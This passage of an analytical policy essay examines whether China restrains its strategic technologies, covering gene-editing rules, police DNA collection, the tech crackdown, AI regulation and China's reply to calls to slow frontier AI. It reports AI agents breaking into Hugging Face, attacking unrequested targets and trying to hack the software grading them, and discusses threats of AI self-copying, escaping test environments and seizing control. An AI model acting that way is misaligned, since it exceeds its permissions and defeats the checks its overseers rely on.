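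Private clinics and firms are harder to supervise. Zhang warned in 2023 that the ethics-review measures did not deal properly with private ventures outside conventional research institutes. The 2026 regulation closes part of this gap. A company can sponsor a trial but must run it in a top-tier hospital, and the research bans apply to everyone. Local health officials still have to find the clinics that break these rules.

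### He Jiankui returns to research

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and is editing genes again, in mice. In January 2026 he told The New York Times that he was working in a Beijing laboratory on Alzheimer's disease and an inherited muscle disorder. An unnamed sponsor pays for his flat in a government-backed research centre, and he says a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen has offered him a post. The authorities have taken his passport but let him speak freely. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American scholar who has known him for years, thinks the authorities see him as a potential asset as rivalry with the West grows.

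He Jiankui sees the 2026 regulation as a sign that China is opening up to heritable editing, according to the Russian news site Holod. He cites its definition of clinical research, which includes implanting altered embryos. The regulation also requires hospitals to keep permanent records when research affects offspring. But it forbids anything that other laws ban, and the criminal law still bans implanting altered embryos. His reading is plausible only as a guess about the future, since China would already have a procedure for supervising such trials if it lifted the ban.

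### The police collect DNA on a mass scale

The state places far looser limits on its own use of genetics. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim population, were collecting DNA from all residents aged 12 to 65, in part through free health checks. In a 2020 report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Emile Dirks and James Leibold found that police across China were also taking blood from men and boys not suspected of any crime. They estimated that the police aimed to collect 35 to 70 million samples. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons almost unchanged, so one man's sample can help police identify his male relatives.

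The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto estimated in 2022 that police in Tibet had collected DNA from between a quarter and a third of the population over six years. Chinese police say their DNA databases help them solve crimes and find missing people. Police in many democracies keep DNA databases too, but they generally take samples from people who have been arrested or convicted.

Researchers in China need an ethics review and written consent before experimenting on people, but the police face no comparable check when they collect genetic samples. China's *Regulations on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2024) leave the collection of samples for criminal investigations to other laws. The country's criminal procedure law mentions taking samples from suspects and victims, which hardly covers millions of people with no link to a crime.

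China's rules on genetic resources are strict mainly about who may collect samples for research and send them abroad. Song, Liu and Meng explain in *Statistic tells* (2025) that China treats its citizens' genetic material as a strategic national asset. After the scandal, the government also threatened scientists with lifetime bans in particularly serious cases, AFP reported in *China tightens rules on genetic research after designer-baby scandal* (2019). Yet Song and colleagues found that the science ministry imposed no administrative penalties in this field from 2021 to 2024, after eight in the previous six years. They think this is because applicants increasingly withdrew faulty permits themselves, though weak enforcement would produce the same figures.

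Military hospitals are partly exempt from the new biomedical regulation. The State Council leaves supervision of these hospitals to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and the commission is to use the regulation as a reference. Civilian health officials therefore cannot check whether these hospitals follow it.

### Growth, reputation or a cheap promise?

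China first prohibited heritable editing in 2003, when its average income was less than a third of the 2018 level, so wealth does not explain the ban itself. Later growth may have helped pay for better supervision, but the tougher penalties followed a scandal.

The ban is not unique to rich authoritarian states. A 2020 survey of 96 countries, cited by Zou and colleagues, found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Japan, a wealthy democracy, made implanting edited embryos a crime only in July 2026, more than five years after China did. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*, offenders face up to ten years in prison.

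Concern for reputation fits the timing better. Foreign scientists had already criticized Chinese embryo research as too loosely regulated, and He Jiankui's announcement came just before an international summit on gene editing. In Shanghai, too, serious punishment followed exposure abroad. Foreign distrust could also be expensive, now that China's share of new clinical trials worldwide has risen from 1 percent in 2009 to 32 percent in 2025. In August 2026 two members of the US Congress cited the three deaths when they urged the American drug regulator to look harder at Chinese trial data. Under Solingen's theory, rulers protect industries that depend on foreign markets, so it would predict some caution here.

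Chinese scientists and officials may also sincerely think heritable editing is wrong or too dangerous. It is hard to distinguish that belief from concern for reputation because the government gives up so little by banning the practice. Edited babies currently offer no military advantage, and no rival country is pulling ahead by producing them. A police DNA database, by contrast, gives the state more power over its citizens, and China has expanded its databases while growing richer. The party-control theory predicts this combination of strict rules for private scientists and few for the police.

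China's rules would face a harder test if another rich country allowed heritable editing and clinics there began to profit from it. China would then have to decide whether the conditions in its 2024 guidelines had been met, and its biotech companies would have a reason to argue that they had.

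## China's rules for its technology and AI companies since 2020

After the gene-editing scandal, China's government tightened its rules for scientists and hospitals. In 2020 it began a crackdown on its largest technology companies, and soon afterwards it started writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the AI rules apply to products that companies offer to the public. Meanwhile, the government has promoted AI across the economy and bought it for its police.

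### The campaign of 2020–2022

For years Chinese officials largely left companies such as Alibaba, which runs the country's biggest online shops, alone. In autumn 2020 Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, was preparing the largest stock-market listing in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulation in a speech in late October. The authorities then stopped the listing 48 hours before trading was due to start, as the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes in *Agility Over Stability* (2022).

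Many Western reporters treated this as punishment for the speech. Zhang told The Wire China that the central bank already had good reasons to worry. Ant arranged consumer loans with money from state banks and carried little of the risk itself. Regulators were already trying to restrain the company, and the central bank had drafted stricter rules that summer, though the speech may explain the timing.

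Other agencies soon took action too. In 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba and the food-delivery company Meituan a total of $3.3 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The CAC fined Didi about $1.2 billion in July 2022.

The government also acted against businesses it thought harmed children. According to Mint, it limited most minors to one hour of video games on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. It also forced companies that taught school subjects to become non-profits, which wiped out much of an industry worth about $100 billion. Zhang writes in her book *High Wire* that by March 2022, China's technology giants had lost $2 trillion in market value from their peak a year earlier.

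The government eased its regulation of technology companies when the economy weakened. In *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) dates the slump to early 2023 and describes a turn towards stimulus and lighter regulation. That July, the newsletter Pekingnology reported that China's second-ranking leader had publicly encouraged the big technology companies. In December, share prices fell sharply after regulators proposed new limits on video games. Zhang thinks the fall taught every agency to be extremely careful.

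The campaign shows that an authoritarian government can impose huge losses on its most successful companies. But its main targets were shopping, lending, taxis, games and tutoring, so the state was not restraining itself in a strategic technology. Zhang said in The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the campaign helped the state steer investors towards "hard tech", such as chips and advanced manufacturing. The government was strict while the economy looked strong and relented when the economy slumped, so limits that depend on prosperity may disappear in a recession.

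### Why regulation swings between leniency and severity

Zhang thinks China was lenient before 2020 and severe afterwards for the same reason. Its top leaders are very powerful, but they are generalists who leave the details to specialized agencies. Those agencies answer to the leaders, not voters. As long as the leaders want an industry to grow, an official who restricts it risks contradicting them, so most agencies hold back.

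Companies reinforce this caution by lobbying. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, has submitted more than 50 proposals to the national legislature, and some firms have investors from politically powerful families. Censorship also limits public complaints. Problems can therefore grow for years before leaders understand how serious they are.

Once China's leaders see a threat to social stability, they order a campaign, and every agency's incentives reverse. Officials now want to show loyalty and gain powers before rival agencies do. Companies rarely resist, and the courts seldom restrain an agency that goes too far. Investors become alarmed, the economy suffers, and the leaders tell the agencies to ease off.

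Other observers explain the campaign differently. The China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette pointed out that inequality and gaps in regulation were years old by 2020, and suspected that Xi Jinping wanted to give officials a chance to prove their loyalty before the 2022 Party congress. More sympathetic observers thought China was curbing monopolies that Western governments had failed to control. Zhang accepts part of each view. Her own explanation also accounts for the retreat after the crackdown, but it is hard to disprove because it allows for both strict and lenient regulation.

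In 2024 Zhang said that China was at the start of a new cycle and that regulators would tend to "do too little" about large AI companies. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarizes her warning that top policymakers might notice the harm too late to reverse it. A similar delay was expensive in online lending, and it might be far more dangerous with a technology that could escape human control.

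### Algorithms and synthetic media

The Party's concern about AI began with news feeds. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a popular news app, for spreading inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed algorithms that chose stories by popularity and each reader's tastes. Officials had also noticed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. Zhang concludes that fear of losing control over public discussion was the main reason for China's early AI rules.

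The first major set of rules took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, the software that selects the posts, videos or products a user sees. The rules address addiction, discrimination and the use of personal data to charge customers different prices. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion must file information about those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

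Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. They cover text, voices, images and video that AI has generated or altered, including deepfakes, and require providers to label some of this material. China was the first country to regulate such material this way.

### Generative AI: the draft and the final text

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By February 2023, Chinese authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer it on their platforms. In April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August.

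Companies had complained that parts of the draft were impossible to obey. In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from research institutes and technology companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. Summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), the Library of Congress (2023) and the International Bar Association identify further concessions.

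| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Must uphold "core socialist values" |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate and objective | Providers must take effective steps to improve it |
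| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline |
| Users | Real-name checks; no profiling from what they type | Neither provision |
| Security assessment | All services for the public | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilize people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | None of its own, but penalties in other laws still apply |

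Large companies gained little when the draft's fines were dropped, because the fines came to at most about $14,000. The other concessions were more valuable. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot always tells the truth, so a strict duty to guarantee it could have kept every product off the market.

Zhang interprets the final text as a victory for the ministries responsible for industry, science and economic planning over the CAC. It kept the ban on content that challenges the political system but dropped the ban on profiling users. This is fairly strong evidence that political control of content was what the government was least willing to give up for growth.

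### From filing to launch

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. A company can develop a chatbot and use it internally without meeting these requirements.

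Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, describes the tests. The company asks its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting people to overthrow the state to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". The company must also screen its training data similarly. It then waits for the regulator's decision, which took several months for some early applicants.

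Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, but at first only invited users could try it. The draft rules came out in April and the final ones in July. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Sun and Zeng note that eleven companies had reportedly received approval by 4 September.

After launching a service, a company must still accept complaints, remove illegal material and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a serious violation.

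This process gives regulators real power over product launches. But the tests Sheehan describes mainly measure what a chatbot will say. A model could answer every political question correctly and still be able to break into computer systems or evade its operator's control.

### Labels, companions and agents

Later rules cover a wider range of harms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to a second article in Mint. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional contact. Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence on these services as a separate risk, according to a blog at the University of Cologne.

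The newest policy concerns AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it on 8 May. A few days later, Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reported that a national database had recorded 111 security flaws connected with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in two weeks.

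China's AI agent policy divides uses by risk. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, sectors such as healthcare and public safety will be subject to mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls. Companies in low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Users should be able to see what an agent is doing and make the final decision. The authorities also plan to give agents digital identities to make them traceable.

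The same document also encourages the use of agents, listing 19 applications from scientific research to public administration. The broader "AI Plus" programme sets targets for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials who have to meet these targets have a reason to interpret the safety requirements loosely.

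China's regulation of AI agents will depend heavily on a mandatory national safety standard, which the government formally commissioned in July 2026. Xinhua reports that it will apply to agents offered to the public and turn general safety principles into requirements that inspectors can test. The stated risks include agents that misuse tools, exceed their permissions or depart from what the user intended. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company with its own AI business, is one of three organizations leading the drafting. Its engineers know the technology, but the company would also have to comply with any strict requirements.

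### Loss of control in the Safety Governance Framework

China's most explicit official warnings about losing control of AI are in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and could then compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

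The second version, in September 2025, added that such behaviour could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that this principle concerned threats to human survival. The Chinese government has acknowledged a danger that many people associate mainly with Western researchers.

A third version came out on 14 September 2026 and pays more attention to AI agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise products.

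| Document | Date | Legal force | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | In force March 2022 | Binding | Services that select content for users |
| Deep synthesis rules | In force January 2023 | Binding | AI-generated or altered media |
| Generative AI rules | In force August 2023 | Binding | Services for the public |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Binding | AI-generated content |
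| Rules on human-like services | Issued April 2026 | Binding | Sustained emotional interaction |
| Agent policy | Issued May 2026 | Guidelines, with mandatory standards to follow | Developing and using agents |
| Agent safety standard | Commissioned July 2026 | Binding once in force | Agents for the public |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued September 2026 | Voluntary | AI risks in general |

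The agent policy brings concern about losing control of AI closer to binding law. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls for developers to be able to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. This aim is practical and much narrower than preventing a superhuman AI from seizing power. The planned standard could make these controls enforceable, at least for consumer products.

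### Whom the rules exempt

The generative AI rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use a model but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. Zhang cites this exemption as an example of regulators doing too little. A developer could train a very capable model and use it to speed up its own research without going through the approval process.

The rules also do not cover a model that the police or army use only internally, because such a model is not a public service. The recommendation and deep synthesis rules are somewhat broader, but they too concern online services. None of these rules limits how capable a model may become.

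Research is subject to some oversight. In 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies issued ethics review guidelines under which AI models should be robust, controllable and transparent. Such reviews can achieve little when an institution's own committee fails to insist on its safety requirements, as the Shanghai gene-editing trial showed.

The government also has too many interests in AI to be a detached regulator. Zhang describes it as a policymaker, investor, data supplier and customer. She thinks these ties weaken its commitment to strict rules, and that American limits on chip exports have weakened it further by intensifying the rivalry between the two countries.

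### The police as a customer

The best evidence on the government's role as a customer comes from facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads police to buy more of this technology, whether the technology helps them prevent further unrest, and whether the contracts make suppliers more innovative.

"AI-tocracy" combines three sets of records. The first covers 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats, taken from a database of news reports. The second consists of 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies, selected from almost three million government contracts. One of them, from the province of Heilongjiang in 2018, called for a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The third counts the new software that these companies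 registered with the industry ministry.

After unrest, local police bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras. Something else, such as fast local growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather could predict. Weather affects whether people gather in the streets but should have little direct influence on what the police buy. The results were similar.

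The researchers also used weather to estimate whether the technology worked. Weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. This suggests that police surveillance reduced unrest, although *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) notes that the researchers could not measure the effect directly.

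The suppliers benefited too. Two years after getting its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the new software was for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

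These figures count new products and major upgrades, which the researchers describe as small inventions rather than breakthroughs. The data end before the chatbot boom. Police files full of faces are valuable for training facial recognition but would be much less useful for training a language model, so the result may not apply to today's most capable AI systems.

Government demand can encourage innovation in a democracy too. The researchers compare their finding with American military research, which helped create the internet. In China, though, the technology also makes the rulers harder to challenge, so they have a political reason to keep it advancing. The argument that authoritarian states limit their strategic technologies once they grow richer predicts the opposite.

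The technology has also spread abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found 250 Chinese export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, compared with 215 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest. The study counts deals, not their value, so it does not show how much more China sold.

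### Do the rules protect the public or the Party?

Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that China has largely caught up with the United States in AI during the four years it has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He says the tests delayed some products and persuaded a few companies to move into industrial AI, but did not stop the leading firms. He attributes this to narrow rules that officials could issue quickly and revise, and to years of meetings in which regulators learned how the technology works.

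China's progress in AI is clear. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 35 notable Chinese models and 59 American ones in 2025, and concluded that the gap in performance had "effectively closed". American companies have since regained some of their lead. Sheehan attributes China's success mainly to its researchers, capital and engineering, and does not claim that regulation caused it.

There is much less evidence that the rules reduced harm. Sheehan lists what they require but gives no figures showing that fraud, psychological harm or discrimination has fallen. Zhang wrote in 2024 that the generative AI rules offered "little protective value" to the Chinese public and mainly signaled support for the industry. She said in spring 2024 that regulators had not investigated any firm for data violations under those rules.

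If she is right about enforcement, China's success is weak evidence that an AI industry could thrive under strict regulation. Companies may have competed well partly because officials vigorously enforced only the political requirements. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* makes a similar point about China and the United Arab Emirates, where the national goal of developing AI often overrides privacy and copyright laws.

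Although their conclusions differ, Sheehan and Zhang both say that the original purpose of the generative AI rules was to protect censorship. Sheehan thinks regulators have broadened their aims since about 2024, and the rules on labels and emotional dependence support this view. Zhang made her judgement before most of these rules appeared. On present evidence, the rules at first protected the Party and have since begun to protect users as well.

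These two aims sometimes coincide. An agent that leaks data or attacks other computers threatens its users and also worries the security services, so the government has good reason to enforce a rule against such behavior. The aims conflict when the police use AI to watch the public, and the rules for companies do little to restrain the police.

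## Whether China will slow its own frontier AI

None of China's rules for AI companies limits how capable a model may become. In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies called for AI capabilities to grow more slowly. Beijing's response is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether China would restrain its frontier AI, though an imperfect one, because the American government did not offer to slow down either.

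### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second was an incident in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

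Pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside experts would confirm that they had. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
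2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Amodei did not count on the third step, so he wanted democracies to have as large a lead over China as possible. He urged Washington to tighten chip export controls and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. He therefore proposed seeking China's agreement to slow down while also trying to keep China behind.

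Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If no lead is large enough, American companies will always have a reason to put off slowing down. She also thinks Americans overrate China's advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

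### Beijing's reply

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the proposal. On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes an editorial in the state-owned China Daily: "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the state-backed Global Times wrote that Amodei's true aim was to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

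On the same day, China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that the possibility of humans losing control of it demanded "attention and vigilance". Chinese officials thus acknowledged the danger that Amodei had described while their colleagues rejected his remedy, so the rejection can't be explained simply by ignorance of the problem.

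Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had also warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. A government can address those dangers by policing users and companies, without slowing the technology. According to the same report, Beijing treats security regulation at home and competition abroad as entirely separate, and is reluctant to accept outside limits on development.

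Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in December that "development is paramount." He argued that regulators should not curb progress because of any single worry, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays these remarks from the South China Morning Post's report of the event.

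Gao does not set policy, but if the government adopted his exception, China would for the first time limit what an AI system can do, not just what companies offer the public. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, however. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, warned at the forum that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

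Gong Ke, who directs another Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, which innovates under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. His comparison partly undermines his argument, because aviation regulators slow the industry down when they think safety requires it, and a new aircraft model can't carry passengers until they certify it.

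### The September summit and Trump's refusal

The American government rejected a slowdown too. President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and Vice-President JD Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to continue the dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

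An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. An American company's AI agents could break into Chinese infrastructure by accident, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. But the two governments had not publicly said what counts as an incident or who would respond to one.

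The agreement contains no limit on training or capabilities. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing therefore never had to decide whether to accept a mutual slowdown. It rejected a plan from a private American company, but that is much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a serious offer from Washington.

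China also wants a wider forum. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The United States has less control there over who takes part and what they discuss. But agreement among so many governments would probably take much longer, and Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation".

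### Did the November dialogue take place?

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described an agenda for November. The two sides would first discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

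It is unclear whether this meeting happened. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still discussing in the Chinese outlet Caixin what the next round should cover. In December, the South China Morning Post reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

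The Shenzhen summit produced one new understanding, at least according to Bessent. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

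VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody defines which decisions belong to humans. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so China could keep to it while making its models as powerful as it likes.

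### The export controls proposed in October

The new limits on frontier AI that the Chinese government proposed that autumn apply to exports. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts 14 bans and 26 licensing requirements. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counts 23 items related to AI.

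A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- **Computing power:** its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. On 20 October no released Chinese model had come close. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had passed this mark, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.
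- **Ranking:** it is among the world's top ten for overall performance, use, safety, training efficiency or another such measure. The draft does not name a ranking organization, and rankings often disagree.

The size threshold matters most for China at present. Companies short of chips often build models that activate only a small part of their network for each task. Counting operations understates how capable these models are, but the size threshold still covers them because it counts parameters. A company could avoid it, though, by keeping its model just under two trillion parameters.

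The licence would cover a model's parameters, source code and design, and techniques for training it and running it faster. Open-weight models, which most leading Chinese developers publish, would get an "automatic licence". A ministry spokesperson suggested that a company could report a release and proceed at once. No such procedure exists yet for technology, and an automatic licence for goods usually takes ten working days. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services without a licence. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

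In late October the bans and licences were still a draft, and the ministries had allowed a month for comments. But one rule took effect immediately, and companies must now register any export of a listed technology before they go ahead. ChinaTalk thinks officials are using the registrations to learn what they should license. Colville also thinks the aim is to monitor open-weight releases more than to obstruct them, though he notes that officials could later use the system to delay or block a release.

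These controls would not slow Chinese AI, because they apply only when technology goes to foreigners, for instance when a company sells it or licenses it abroad, or comes under foreign control. A developer in Beijing could still train a model far above all three thresholds and use it in China without a licence. The rule on foreign control follows Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. A Chinese security review forced the companies to undo the deal.

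The draft would ban Chinese companies outright from exporting AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping from closed test environments or copying itself. Safety researchers fear these abilities because they could help an AI escape human control. But the draft would not stop Chinese companies from building such systems. Under the definition used here, that is not self-restraint, because China would be keeping a strategic technology for itself.

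The licences could still make the world somewhat safer, because a government that checks an open-weight model before its release has a chance to block a dangerous one. How much they help depends on whether officials test the models or approve them automatically.

### Would the Party build something it could not control?

The most hopeful argument about Beijing is Tegmark's, that the Party wants to stay in control. An AI beyond human control would threaten the Party whether a Chinese or an American laboratory built it. If China's leaders understood this, they would have a selfish reason to stop developing such AI, even without an agreement and even if China were ahead.

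Some influential Chinese experts take this danger seriously. Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of a leading Chinese AI institute, attended a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a statement on red lines for AI. Xue frequently advises the government (Bit Wise, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, 2024). Xi's call for human control and the Safety Governance Framework suggest that such concerns have reached China's top leaders.

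But leaders will give up a technology for this reason only if they believe that control is impossible, not just difficult. Gong Ke described AI as an engineering system that humans build, not an uncontrollable natural force. A government that agrees with him will ask its engineers for better controls and keep developing AI. The Party also has to fear an American AI that obeys its owners. If its leaders think this is more likely than an AI that no one can control, their desire for control gives them a reason to go faster. Soviet leaders faced a similar choice after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, and they moved the work elsewhere instead of ending it.

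### A follower short of chips

China cannot yet train the very largest models, so its officials give up little by warning about them. In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, partly because of American limits on chip exports. One analyst thought they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026).

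The shortage worsened in November, when the US commerce department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Ukrainian news site Fraza, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu may have to postpone GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, from late 2026 to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Such delays would result from a lack of computing power rather than a choice to slow down.

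This explanation doesn't easily account for Beijing's hostility to pacing. A follower should welcome a plan under which the leaders slow down, since it could use the time to catch up. Chinese commentators might have praised Amodei and then ignored him. They probably held back because his plan also called for tighter chip controls, so praising it would have meant endorsing measures aimed at China. Some also thought the offer was insincere. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

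### Growth first, superintelligence later

Another explanation is that Beijing mainly wants AI to make factories, hospitals and government offices more productive. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen whose views are summarized in China Policy's *AI follows a ‘mass route’ with stronger application potential*, thinks the United States follows an "elite route" focused on frontier models and artificial general intelligence, while China follows a "mass route" of wide use. If he is right, Beijing rejected pacing because it would delay the benefits of wide use to prevent a disaster that Beijing considers remote.

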